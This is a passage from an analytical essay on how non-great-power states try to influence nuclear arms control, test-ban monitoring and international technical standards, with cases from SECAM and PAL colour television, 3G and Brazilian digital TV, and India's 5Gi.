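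ASEAN later changed course. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister said China would sign the protocol to the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty as soon as the documents were ready, Reuters' *Malaysia says China will sign Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone treaty* (2025) reported. By September he said the United States had also shown interest in signing without conditions, according to The Sun Malaysia's *China's SEANWFZ protocol signing preparations progressing well, says Mohamad* (2025). NTI's page on the treaty still listed no signature by a nuclear power when NTI stopped updating it in April 2026.

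Hoang (2023), of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, argues that China wants to sign to look like a responsible nuclear power and to claim the moral high ground over the United States and its allies. This rivalry could help ASEAN get a signature, but it would be less useful for changing conduct, because a power that signs to embarrass its rival will choose a promise that requires little change from it.

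### A ban without the nuclear powers

Governments that had lost patience with the NPT reviews created the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort. The negotiations followed the General Assembly's rules, which allow majority decisions, and no nuclear-armed state took part. In July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty prohibits developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it took effect in January 2021.

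The ban treaty has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Tonga is among the most recent signatories. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the nine nuclear-armed states remain outside, along with the rest of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which are under American nuclear protection. At the 1997 NPT meeting, many of these allies sided with the non-aligned states against the nuclear powers. The ban treaty separates them from the non-aligned states, because joining would require them to renounce the protection of American weapons.

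The first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 under a South African president, with 46 other states observing. It adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported. In the declaration, members rejected nuclear deterrence as a fallacy and called on all other states to join. They also urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as artificial intelligence enters command and early-warning systems.

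The most practical decision was a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help from governments and other organizations (Associated Press report in WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). The members postponed an international trust fund, so the programme depends on voluntary offers.

Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the conference had influenced nuclear powers even in their absence. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had just widened its law on compensating victims of its tests. The timing suggests a link, but neither step affected any weapons, and France has had a compensation law since 2010, seven years before the ban treaty existed.

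The ban treaty seems to bother the nuclear powers. In October 2020 the United States wrote to states that had ratified it, urging them to withdraw. Still, its history so far fits what Krasner and Drezner would predict for a rule made over the objections of the strongest states. A majority adopted it, the nuclear powers stayed out, and none of them has given up a warhead because of it. Supporters reply that a ban works slowly, by making the weapons shameful to own. Nine years is too short to refute that, but the arsenals are not moving toward disarmament.

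### Who reduced the arsenals?

The figures below are rounded estimates of the number of nuclear warheads worldwide. The later figures include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Indonesia cited the 1998 figure at that year's NPT meeting.

| Year | Warheads | Stage of the effort to hold the powers to their word |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 39,000 | The NPT opens for signature with Article VI |
| 1986 | 70,000 | The members have held three review conferences |
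| 1998 | 36,000 | The 1995 package is three years old |
| 2010 | 22,000 | Members adopt the 64 actions |
| 2017 | 15,000 | The ban treaty opens for signature |
| 2026 | More than 12,000 | The third NPT review in a row fails |

During the first eighteen years of the NPT, the global number of nuclear warheads rose by about 80 per cent. It fell by almost half over the next twelve years. In that period the Cold War ended, the superpowers signed treaties on medium- and long-range missiles and withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Much of this happened before the 1995 package, and none of it required a vote by non-nuclear states.

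The timing of American cuts also fits the promises poorly. The stockpile stayed between 10,000 and 11,000 warheads from 1995 to 2000, when the commitments were new. It then fell by nearly half under Bush because military planners thought they needed fewer weapons, even though his administration had disowned the thirteen steps. The reviews may have strengthened officials who favoured reductions, and governments liked to have cuts to report at them, but such effects would be hard to detect in the stockpile figures.

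Third countries can claim more credit for some specific reductions. In August 1987 West Germany offered to scrap its 72 Pershing 1a missiles, whose warheads were in American custody, if the superpowers concluded their treaty on medium-range missiles. The offer removed an obstacle that Moscow had raised to a deal both superpowers already wanted, and they signed the treaty that December. South Africa, acting on its own, destroyed its entire nuclear arsenal.

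When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had more than 3,000 Soviet strategic warheads on their territory. All three agreed to join the NPT as non-nuclear states and to send the weapons to Russia, which dismantled many of them. Ukraine had the most warheads but lacked the codes to launch them, and it delayed joining until it had secured compensation and security assurances. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day, and the last warheads left the country in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

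New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, told the ban treaty's review conference that strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972, and that the world's stockpile would probably grow. BASIC (2026), a British think tank, observes that pressure within the NPT nevertheless falls mainly on Iran, North Korea and states that might seek a bomb, such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

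## Can scientific expertise stand in for power? Monitoring a nuclear test ban

A ban on nuclear tests gave third countries an unusual chance to influence the outcome. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether anyone could detect cheating, and a country without nuclear weapons could learn as much about detection as either of them.

### Earthquake or explosion?

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on nuclear tests in 1954. Four years later, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor one. They agreed that explosions in the air or the sea were easy to detect from sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. But a deep underground explosion traps its debris and can be detected only by its seismic waves, which can look like those of a small earthquake.

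The experts designed a network of about 180 monitoring posts. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), it would have recognized 90 per cent of earthquakes equal in strength to a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to check the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 events a year and the American side at 100. Washington and London insisted on a right to inspect suspicious sites, but Moscow feared that inspectors would spy.

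Science mattered to this dispute because seismologists could make inspections more effective without persuading Moscow to accept more of them. If a country has 40 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors may visit four of them, chosen at random, a single hidden test has a 10 per cent chance of being inspected. If better instruments identify 30 of the tremors as earthquakes, the same four visits raise that chance to 40 per cent.

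### The memorandum of April 1962

On 16 April 1962 the eight non-aligned members of the ENDC proposed a compromise. Monitoring would start from the observation posts that countries already ran. An international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would study the data. Governments would have to give the commission the facts it needed to explain any suspicious event. The commission would report its assessment, and each government would decide what to do about the treaty.

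On inspections, the memorandum said that the parties "could invite the Commission to visit their territories", but not whether a government that refused to invite the scientists would be breaking its duty to supply the facts. This vagueness let both sides accept the text as a basis for talks. Its sponsors described it as a set of new thoughts, not a full blueprint.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued over the meaning of the eight non-aligned states' memorandum in a subcommittee where none of the eight had a seat. According to the minutes of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, the Soviet delegate accused the West of violating the memorandum's letter and spirit by reading compulsory inspection into it. A Western delegate complained that Moscow treated it as "a sort of sacred document" and would not discuss the details.

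The American delegation privately thought this Soviet rigidity was useful. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, the delegation warned that the United States would be in a difficult position if Moscow presented a draft treaty as carrying out the memorandum. It advised relating any new American move "at least superficially" to the eight-nation proposals.

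In August 1962 Britain and the United States borrowed from third countries' proposals when they offered a draft of a complete ban with an international scientific commission and nationally run monitoring stations, but they kept compulsory inspection. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans lowered their demand to seven. Ethiopia, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic suggested three or four, but neither side accepted this.

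In July 1963 the three nuclear powers agreed to a partial test ban in Moscow, after less than two weeks of talks that did not include the eight non-aligned states. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor for itself. It left out underground tests because the rivals could not agree on inspection and because, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna note in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, there was not yet an adequate scientific basis for verifying a ban on them.

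The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. Ringdal (1987) found that it moved tests underground without significantly reducing their number. The United States exploded a device of nearly five megatons beneath an Alaskan island in 1971, and the Soviet Union exploded a four-megaton device in the Arctic two years later.

### Swedish and Norwegian seismology

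Sweden kept studying how to monitor underground tests. Myrdal, its chief disarmament negotiator, could hardly contradict the superpowers using their own figures. In 1969 she attended the opening of a seismic station near Hagfors, in western Sweden, on granite with little background vibration. Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic report in *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors* that the Swedish defence research agency built the station to record nuclear tests and share the data with other countries.

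The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the Swedish government had founded in 1966, brought together seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. Its 1969 report, *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions*, found that explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere. Explosions below one kiloton remained difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled them by setting them off in a large cavity. The seismologists thought 50 to 100 good stations could monitor the world.

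Norway, an American ally, had a different advantage in its bedrock, which carries seismic signals from the Soviet Union well. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large seismic array there, a group of linked instruments whose combined recordings reveal faint signals. The array had 22 clusters of sensors spread over 110 kilometres, and the agreement allowed open sharing of the data. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that when researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War, they found that the array had detected every test.

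Norwegian expertise therefore depended heavily on one of the rivals. In 1976 the Pentagon's research agency told Norway it would shrink the array. Norwegian and American scientists responded by designing a much smaller kind of array that picked up high-frequency signals from events up to 3,000 kilometres away. The first one opened in 1985 and became the model for stations in several countries.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

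In 1973 two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left an expert meeting in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. Sweden submitted papers on the idea in March 1976, and that July the ENDC's successor set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Swedes chaired it for all of its twenty years, first Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman, while Frode Ringdal of Norway served as scientific secretary. Members came from both blocs and from non-aligned countries such as India and Egypt.

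The group's main work was to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data and test it in three trials.

| Trial | Dates | Stations | Countries taking part | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 | 37 | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 | 34 | The same three and Canberra |
| Third | 1 January 1995 to February 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by August 1996 | 60 | One, in Arlington, Virginia |

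In the first trial, stations sent only a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, over the network that weather services use. The second trial added the recordings themselves and exposed a weakness in having several centres. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), all four centres had reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins. More than half of the individual signals did not match any event. For the third trial, the group used a single centre, which ran almost without interruption.

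The scientists avoided the most divisive subject, deciding whether someone had cheated, but even their discussions of future work could become political. The group told the Conference on Disarmament (1986) that some delegations linked its work to progress on a test-ban treaty, while others considered that link outside its technical responsibilities. Its members kept exchanging data throughout the tensions of the early 1980s.

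In 1982 *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, an article in *Scientific American*, argued that the means to police a ban down to very small explosions "unquestionably exist" and that the remaining issues were political. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had come close to a treaty in talks between 1977 and 1980. They had planned to exchange seismic data internationally and to let a country refuse a requested inspection if it gave reasons, much as the eight had suggested in 1962. The talks lapsed as relations worsened, and Ronald Reagan's administration decided not to resume them.

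### What passed into the treaty

Formal negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was now called. The Group of Scientific Experts was already preparing its third trial, so delegates did not have to invent a monitoring system. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) shows how much of the design survived.

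- The treaty has one international data centre, now in Vienna, and national centres that link it to each country's stations.
- Fifty primary seismic stations report continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations supply recordings on request. By August 1996, 32 of the primary and 38 of the auxiliary stations were already running in the trial.
- The same system handles data from other kinds of sensor. The treaty adds 60 stations for low-frequency sound in the air, 11 for sound in the sea and 80 for radioactive particles and gases. This makes 321 stations, and 16 laboratories analyse radioactive samples.

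Negotiators also changed the network. Many auxiliary stations in the trial were in North America, Europe and Australia because countries there had them available. The treaty's experts cut the number of auxiliary stations and chose more sites in regions with poor coverage.

In their 1962 memorandum, the eight wanted independent scientists to assess suspicious events, but under the treaty the Vienna centre only collects, analyses and distributes data. Ringdal and colleagues note that member states must decide for themselves whether anyone has broken the ban. This suits countries with their own experts, such as Norway, better than those without.

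The powers settled the inspection rules by bargaining. China feared intrusive visits and wanted a high threshold for approving them, while the United States wanted a low one. In the final weeks, they agreed that an inspection would need 30 votes in a 51-member council. Third-country science had given them a monitoring network that both could trust, but they still disagreed over inspections, as Washington and Moscow had in 1962.

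### India's veto and Australia's way round it

India had been the first country to propose a halt to testing, but it turned against the treaty in 1996. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, objected that the text contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament. The treaty would also let countries with advanced laboratories keep improving their weapons without explosions. India had security reasons for opposing it too, and in late 1995 American satellites had detected what looked like preparations for an Indian test.

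The most immediate dispute was over which countries had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Britain, China and Russia did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test, so they insisted that all three ratify first. An early draft required ratification by countries that hosted certain monitoring stations. India withdrew the stations it had offered, and the drafters switched to a list of 44 countries with nuclear reactors, which still included India. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not sign then or later.

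The Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in August 1996. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which could decide by majority. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it.

Drezner treated forum-shopping as a tactic of great powers, but here Australia, an American ally, used it successfully against India, a non-aligned state. All five recognized nuclear powers supported the move and signed the treaty on the first day, so Australia had overcome a third country's objection to something that the leading powers wanted. To keep their support, it had to leave the text unchanged, and the treaty still gave each of the 44 countries, including India, a veto over its entry into force.

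### A working network without a treaty in force

The network detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. By 2021 the treaty's organization in Vienna had certified 303 of the 337 stations and laboratories. Any country that wanted to test secretly would now have to keep the explosion very small or muffle it, which would limit what the country could learn from the test.

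Outside expertise has also cleared a country of suspicion. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used recordings from Norwegian, Finnish and other stations to place the seismic event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. By November an American expert panel had agreed that it was not a nuclear explosion.

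It is harder to credit the scientists with ending the tests. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty talks began. The end of the Cold War and domestic pressure explain these halts better than the data trials do. France and China kept testing into 1996 and stopped shortly before they signed, so the approaching treaty probably mattered more to them. The scientists' clearest contribution was having a tested monitoring system ready when the nuclear powers wanted a ban.

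Good monitoring could not persuade every legislature either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests. They also worried about keeping American warheads reliable without testing, a problem that foreign seismologists could not help solve.

By 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, and Tonga's ratification in 2026 completed ratification in the Pacific region, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*. But the treaty still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries it needs to enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

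Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny. *30 years later* (IPPNW, 2026), a commentary from an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, maintains that all the signatories are complying. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that funding problems threatened the network's monitoring.

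In February 2026 an American official made the accusation against China more specific, alleging a secret explosion on 22 June 2020. The head of the treaty's organization, Robert Floyd, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. But the network is designed to detect explosions of roughly 500 tonnes or more, so its data cannot rule out a much smaller one. Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires both the United States and China to ratify it.

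## Can a third country get its needs into a technical standard? Television and mobile networks

Technical standards are largely self-enforcing, so a third country has to get its needs included while engineers and governments are still choosing the specification. Once factories have made millions of sets or phones, hardly anyone will pay to change the standard.

### Colour television, 1965–1966

Three colour systems were competing for Europe in the mid-1960s. The United States had adopted NTSC in 1953. France had SECAM, which the inventor Henri de France patented in 1956, and West Germany had PAL, which Walter Bruch developed a few years later at the electronics company Telefunken.

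NTSC, SECAM and PAL all add two colour signals to a black-and-white picture, as Radio-Electronics' *Color Television Systems* (1966) explained. NTSC sends both signals at once, and the hue depends on the timing of the combined wave. A small delay in transmission shifts the colours, and many European relay lines were not good enough to prevent this. SECAM sends one colour signal with each line of the picture, and the receiver stores it until the other arrives with the next line. PAL uses NTSC's method but reverses one signal on every second line, so an error that pushes red towards green on one line pushes it towards magenta on the next, and the two errors cancel out. According to Time's *Europe*, the systems differed in 5 per cent of their parts.

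That 5 per cent affected who would collect royalties and who could sell sets in which country. West German factories made sets for 25 to 30 per cent less than French ones. In a 1965 note, an adviser to France's information minister warned that French industry could not yet compete if both countries used the same system. The note appears in *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)*, a history of the ITU's radio committee and its effect on French industry. France therefore wanted its own system and foreign customers for it.

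The Soviet Union wanted colour broadcasts by 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, and needed foreign equipment to meet the date. Time reported that the French minister, Alain Peyrefitte, took technicians to Moscow in January 1965 to demonstrate SECAM. Two days before the ITU committee met in Vienna that March, the French and Soviet governments announced that they would cooperate on a system based on SECAM. The adviser hoped that the Soviet choice would lead the rest of Eastern Europe, including East Germany, to adopt SECAM, and that West Germany would then follow East Germany, eliminating both PAL and NTSC.

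At Vienna, 22 of 43 delegations preferred SECAM, 12 preferred PAL, 6 preferred NTSC and 3 gave no opinion. Most of SECAM's supporters came from Eastern Europe. SECAM's majority had little effect because the committee could only recommend a system and, according to Time, its recommendation had to be unanimous.

Other Western European countries moved too, but towards PAL. The British delegation had gone to Vienna to argue for NTSC because the government thought it was technically the best. In May the minister responsible, Tony Benn, told Parliament that it would be a great pity to give up the chance of a world standard (Hansard, 1965). By the next meeting, in Oslo in the summer of 1966, Britain was supporting PAL. The Netherlands had also switched from NTSC to PAL, after Telefunken made a licensing agreement with the Dutch firm Philips.

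At Oslo, 15 delegations preferred the latest version of SECAM and 12 preferred PAL. Three wanted SECAM IV, a newer Franco-Soviet design that was closer to PAL and NTSC, and six had no preference. France and the Soviet Union presented SECAM IV as a way to unite Europe, but only small countries such as Belgium supported it. West Germany and Britain objected that it was still in the laboratory, and they planned to start colour broadcasting in autumn 1967.

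Hasket (1967, *What Happened at Oslo?*) interviewed two American delegates about the deadlock. The French had proposed stopping work on other systems and spending a year perfecting SECAM IV. If it failed, everyone would adopt the existing SECAM, so France would have won either way. When the Swedish chairman asked whether delegates could change their positions, the West Germans said they would need nearly a year of consultations at home. George Brown, one of the two Americans, blamed politics. He was an executive of RCA, the company behind NTSC, but the French adviser's note supports his explanation. The meeting ended with a report that described the systems and recommended none.

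France had less to lose from a split than the rivals in the compatibility table, who each gain 1 point by adopting the other's standard. If a separate standard protects a country's factories, and the government values that protection at more than 1 point, keeping that standard is the better choice whatever the other side does. SECAM did protect French factories. Imports supplied 6 per cent of the colour sets sold in France in 1970 and 19 per cent in 1976. The SECAM patents earned about 500 million francs from research that cost 100 million, partly because PAL used some of them.

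Television sets cost on average 80 per cent more in France than in West Germany in 1967, partly because of SECAM, the French colour standard, and partly because of an older French black-and-white standard that few other countries used. The Soviet deal brought France little money, because the Soviet Union and its allies built their own sets and paid no licence fees.

France and West Germany were allied third countries in the Cold War. Neither could impose its system on all of Europe, but together they shut out an American system that already had ten million sets in use in the United States. This counts against the view that the leading powers decide, and fits the weaker claim that large groups of followers on each side keep a split going.

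### Third-generation mobile, 1998–2000

In the 1990s the ITU tried again for a single world standard, this time for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. For each generation, the ITU publishes requirements, invites candidate technologies designed by others, gathers evaluations from independent groups and approves the candidates that pass. It called the 3G family IMT-2000 and calls the 5G family IMT-2020. Since late 1998, 3GPP has done most of the design work, and its regional bodies publish the specifications as their own standards.

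The ITU received 13 proposals in 1998, according to RF Globalnet (1999). The two leading proposals used CDMA, in which many phones transmit on the same frequencies at once and the receiver tells them apart by a code. The Swedish company Ericsson backed W-CDMA, which suited the GSM networks that covered Europe. The American company Qualcomm backed cdma2000, which let operators with networks built on Qualcomm's older CDMA technology upgrade by adding equipment.

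Europe's standards institute chose W-CDMA in January 1998. According to Ericsson's *A new fight*, Qualcomm refused that spring to license its patents for W-CDMA, and Ericsson responded by withholding its own from cdma2000. Under the ITU's patent policy, such a refusal blocks a proposal, and in December the ITU threatened to drop every CDMA candidate.

Japan had a strong interest in a quick settlement because its largest operator, NTT DoCoMo, was running short of network capacity and planned to launch W-CDMA before anyone else. But it could do little about Qualcomm's patents, and Washington had complained that Japan's standards process was not open enough. RCR Wireless described the Japanese ministry as trapped between the United States and Europe and waiting for the ITU to decide. European Sources Online quoted one observer who thought the Japanese would accept a different design if it became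 the world standard.

Japan could offer a large market and an early customer. With its support, W-CDMA would have two big markets from the start, so Qualcomm could no longer hope to make cdma2000 the only standard. Japan's support also led to a lasting institution, 3GPP, which Japanese standards bodies founded with those of Europe, the United States and South Korea to write the W-CDMA specifications.

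Japan's operators were divided, however. DDI and IDO, two smaller operators, used Qualcomm's older technology and had good reason to prefer cdma2000. During the patent dispute, the ITU (1999) published a list of fourteen operators that included both companies and DoCoMo, along with others from North America, Europe, China and Singapore. Operators had more in common with each other than with the manufacturers, since any delay cost them money. According to the Operators Harmonization Group's *Open Letter to Standard Organizations*, a group of them met in Beijing, London, Tokyo and Toronto to agree on the technical points that separated the systems.

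The hardest of these points to settle was the chip rate, the speed at which a transmitter sends the pieces of its code. Phones that worked on both systems would be cheaper if the two rates were close. W-CDMA's rate came down from 4.096 million chips a second to 3.84 million, close to cdma2000's 3.69 million, but the two never matched. RCR Wireless' *QUALCOMM, ERICSSON LEAVE OTHERS TO DECIDE CHIP RATE* noted that a move away from Qualcomm's rate would force every carrier to start over, including those that hoped to upgrade gradually.

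Ericsson's *A stroke of genius* gives most of the credit for the settlement to a transatlantic business forum. In February 1999 the forum proposed an umbrella under which operators could choose among several versions, and the ITU accepted the idea in March. Ericsson and Qualcomm settled their patent dispute the same month. The Independent reported that many operators around the world had pressed them to settle. In May 2000 the ITU's assembly in Istanbul approved the family of radio interfaces, which included both W-CDMA and cdma2000.

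DoCoMo launched the world's first W-CDMA network in October 2001. The company that had absorbed DDI and IDO chose cdma2000, so Japan had both standards. Japanese support made W-CDMA stronger, and DoCoMo's launch plans gave the companies a deadline. But the patent deal that ended the dispute was between a Swedish and an American company, and the family of standards meant that neither side had to give way.

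### Brazil's terms for digital television, 2006

Brazil had no digital television system of its own to promote, but three suppliers were competing for its market. Lôbo (2006) reported in *And the digital TV format debate continues* that in March 2006 a committee of nine ministers was choosing among the Japanese, European and American systems and kept postponing its announcement. Brazil's broadcasters wanted the Japanese system, ISDB-T, because it combined high definition with good reception on mobile devices. DVB, the industry group behind the European system, wrote in *Brazil decides on a Digital Terrestrial TV system* that ISDB-T also appealed to broadcasters because it let them reach phones directly, without dealing with the telephone companies.

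Each supplier had a different reason to want Brazil to adopt its system. The Americans argued that if the whole hemisphere used one standard, Brazil would become its leading supplier. The European system already had customers in many countries, but the Japanese system had almost none outside Japan. Winning a country of Brazil's size therefore mattered most to Tokyo, which also offered the most in return.

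On 13 April 2006 Japan and Brazil signed a memorandum in which Japan promised to support Brazil's participation in developing its digital television standard further, according to TVyVideo's *Brazil, getting closer to Japan*. Brazil announced its choice of the Japanese system that June. TV Technology's *Brazil adopts Japan's digital TV standard* listed technology transfers, training, semiconductor manufacturing in Brazil and up to $500 million in loans from a Japanese state bank. DVB also reported an exemption from some royalties but described the semiconductor factory only as a possibility.

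Brazil also changed the specification, replacing the Japanese system's MPEG-2 video compression with the newer MPEG-4, which fits a better picture into the same channel. Brazilian universities worked on the compression and on software for interactive programmes. The software interested the government because it could bring public services to homes with a television but no computer. *Digital TV*, from Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the result the "Japanese-Brazilian standard".

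Japan accepted these changes for Brazil and kept MPEG-2 at home, so it gave up little. Brazilian buyers bore some of the cost. When broadcasts began in December 2007, decoder boxes cost nearly $300, which TV Technology's *Brazil begins DTV broadcasts* attributed to the country's unique version. The Brazilian debate also shows how hard it is to say what a country needs. *How digital TV has emerged in Brazil*, an analysis of the government's decrees of 2003 and 2006, concludes that the rules basically reflected what broadcasters wanted, against the wishes of social movements.

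Market size mattered again when neighbouring countries chose a standard. Peru, Argentina, Chile and Venezuela adopted the Brazilian version in 2009, and Ecuador, Paraguay and Bolivia followed in 2010. Uruguay also adopted it that year, reversing an earlier decision to use the European system. Colombia kept the European system. Brazil then lobbied countries outside the region, with less success. TechCentral reported that Brazil was preparing to offer money and other inducements to South Africa, which had agreed with its neighbours in 2006 to use the European standard. South Africa chose a newer version of the European standard.

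In about four years, Brazil had gone from buying Japan's television system to helping sell it. In return, Japan gained users across most of South America for a system that had hardly been used outside Japan.

### India's rural test

India more ambitiously tried to change a standard that the whole industry, including the American and Chinese companies, already shared. India had no standards body of its own when companies were designing earlier generations of mobile networks. Its Telecommunications Standards Development Society (TSDSI) dates from 2014 and joined 3GPP a year later.

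*A Case for Large Cells for Affordable Rural Cellular Coverage* (Amuru, Ganti and colleagues, 2020) explains that earlier ITU tests for rural coverage assumed that base stations stood 1,732 metres apart and that many users were driving at 120 kilometres an hour. Those assumptions fit a motorway in a rich country, but most people in an Indian village are indoors or walking.

India has about 650,000 villages, and the government has been laying optical fibre to the 250,000 that serve as local administrative centres. The cheapest plan is to put one mast at the end of each fibre and reach the surrounding villages from there. If the masts form a regular pattern, each must cover a radius equal to the distance between masts divided by √3. The table combines that rule with the distances that Amuru and colleagues measured from villages to their nearest centre.

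| Distance between masts | Radius to cover | Villages within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 km (earlier tests) | 1 km | Under 10 per cent |
| 6 km (the ITU's test since 2017) | About 3.5 km | Somewhat over 60 per cent |
| 12 km (India's first proposal) | About 6.9 km | Over 95 per cent |

With masts 6 kilometres apart, each covers twelve times the area it would at a spacing of 1,732 metres. But the 6-kilometre spacing was a compromise, and it leaves out more than a third of the villages India wanted to reach.

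In 2017 an Indian delegation to an ITU meeting in Canada secured a new test called Low Mobility Large Cell, which every 5G candidate, including 3GPP's, had to pass. TelecomTalk reported that the delegation included officials, academics, companies and the mobile operators' association, COAI.

However, the ITU tested only the average speed across the area and did not accept India's request to test speeds at its edge, where signals are weakest. The requirement also set a performance target without prescribing a method, so 3GPP could pass without making any Indian technique compulsory.

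### Why the signal reaches further

The technique India wanted concerns the signal from the phone to the mast. A mast typically transmits 20 watts and a phone a fifth of a watt, so the phone's signal has the shorter range. Phones also can't use all the power they have, because an amplifier distorts any signal whose peaks come close to its maximum output. A signal with high peaks therefore has to be sent at a lower average power.

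QPSK, the ordinary method, carries two bits per symbol. According to India's 2019 submission to the ITU, reproduced in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *India's TSDSI candidate IMT 2020 RIT with Low Mobility Large Cell* (2019), the power of a QPSK signal peaks at 5.8 decibels above its average, or 3.8 times the average. With India's method, pi/2-BPSK with a shaping filter, the peak is 1.75 decibels above the average, or 1.5 times.

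The method works in three steps:

1. Each bit becomes a symbol with the value +1 or −1.
2. The phone turns every second symbol by a quarter of a circle, which is π/2 radians. These symbols become +*i* or −*i*, where *i* marks the direction at right angles to the first.
3. A filter adds each symbol to the one before it and divides the sum by √2.

The sum in the third step is always ±1 ± *i*, which has a length of √2 whatever the bits are, so every value has a strength of exactly 1 after the division. The signal's strength varies only slightly between one value and the next, so the phone can run its amplifier close to full power.

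Amuru and colleagues simulated an amplifier with a maximum output of 25 dBm, or about 316 milliwatts. Within 3GPP's limits on interference, it could send QPSK at 21.7 dBm (about 150 milliwatts) and the shaped signal at 24.8 dBm (about 300 milliwatts). Under the common approximation that signals near the ground weaken with the fourth power of distance, doubling the power extends the range by about 20 per cent and the area covered by about 40 per cent.

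The method carries only one bit per symbol, where QPSK carries two, so it suits users with weak signals who would otherwise have no connection. Phones must also be allowed to transmit above the usual limit of 23 dBm, because at that limit they get less than half of the gain in decibels.

### From an option to a rival standard

3GPP included pi/2-BPSK in Release 15, its first 5G specification, but only as an option. Karandikar, a former chairman of TSDSI, writes that this is why the society decided to submit its own 5G technology to the ITU. The technology, called 5Gi, was Release 15 with the Indian waveform and some minor changes. India's government asked other ITU members to support it, and Reliance Jio, one of the country's largest operators, expressed interest in large-cell coverage.

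The submission went to the ITU's meeting in Brazil in July 2019. Independent groups evaluated it over the following year, and in November 2020 the ITU approved it alongside 3GPP's submission. This gave India an officially recognized 5G standard that differed from the one everyone else was building.

ITU approval does not oblige anyone to buy the equipment. In 2021 Indian operators told the government that nobody made 5Gi devices, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Jio and Airtel against 5Gi standard*. Bharti Airtel warned of costly phones and delays. Jio opposed any minimum technical specification for 5G phones. COAI, which had helped win the rural test in 2017, feared that India would need its own production line for handsets. Samsung, which supplied all of Jio's 4G equipment, also wanted one harmonized standard. In a joint report, operators and manufacturers said that phones for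 one system would not work on the other, so travellers would lose service when they entered or left India.

Bhaskar Ramamurthi, the director of IIT Madras and a leading proponent of 5Gi, replied that phones needed only small software changes and that the Indian market was large enough to absorb the cost quickly. A third operator, Vodafone Idea, planned trials. The government encouraged operators to use 5Gi in their trials but never made it compulsory.

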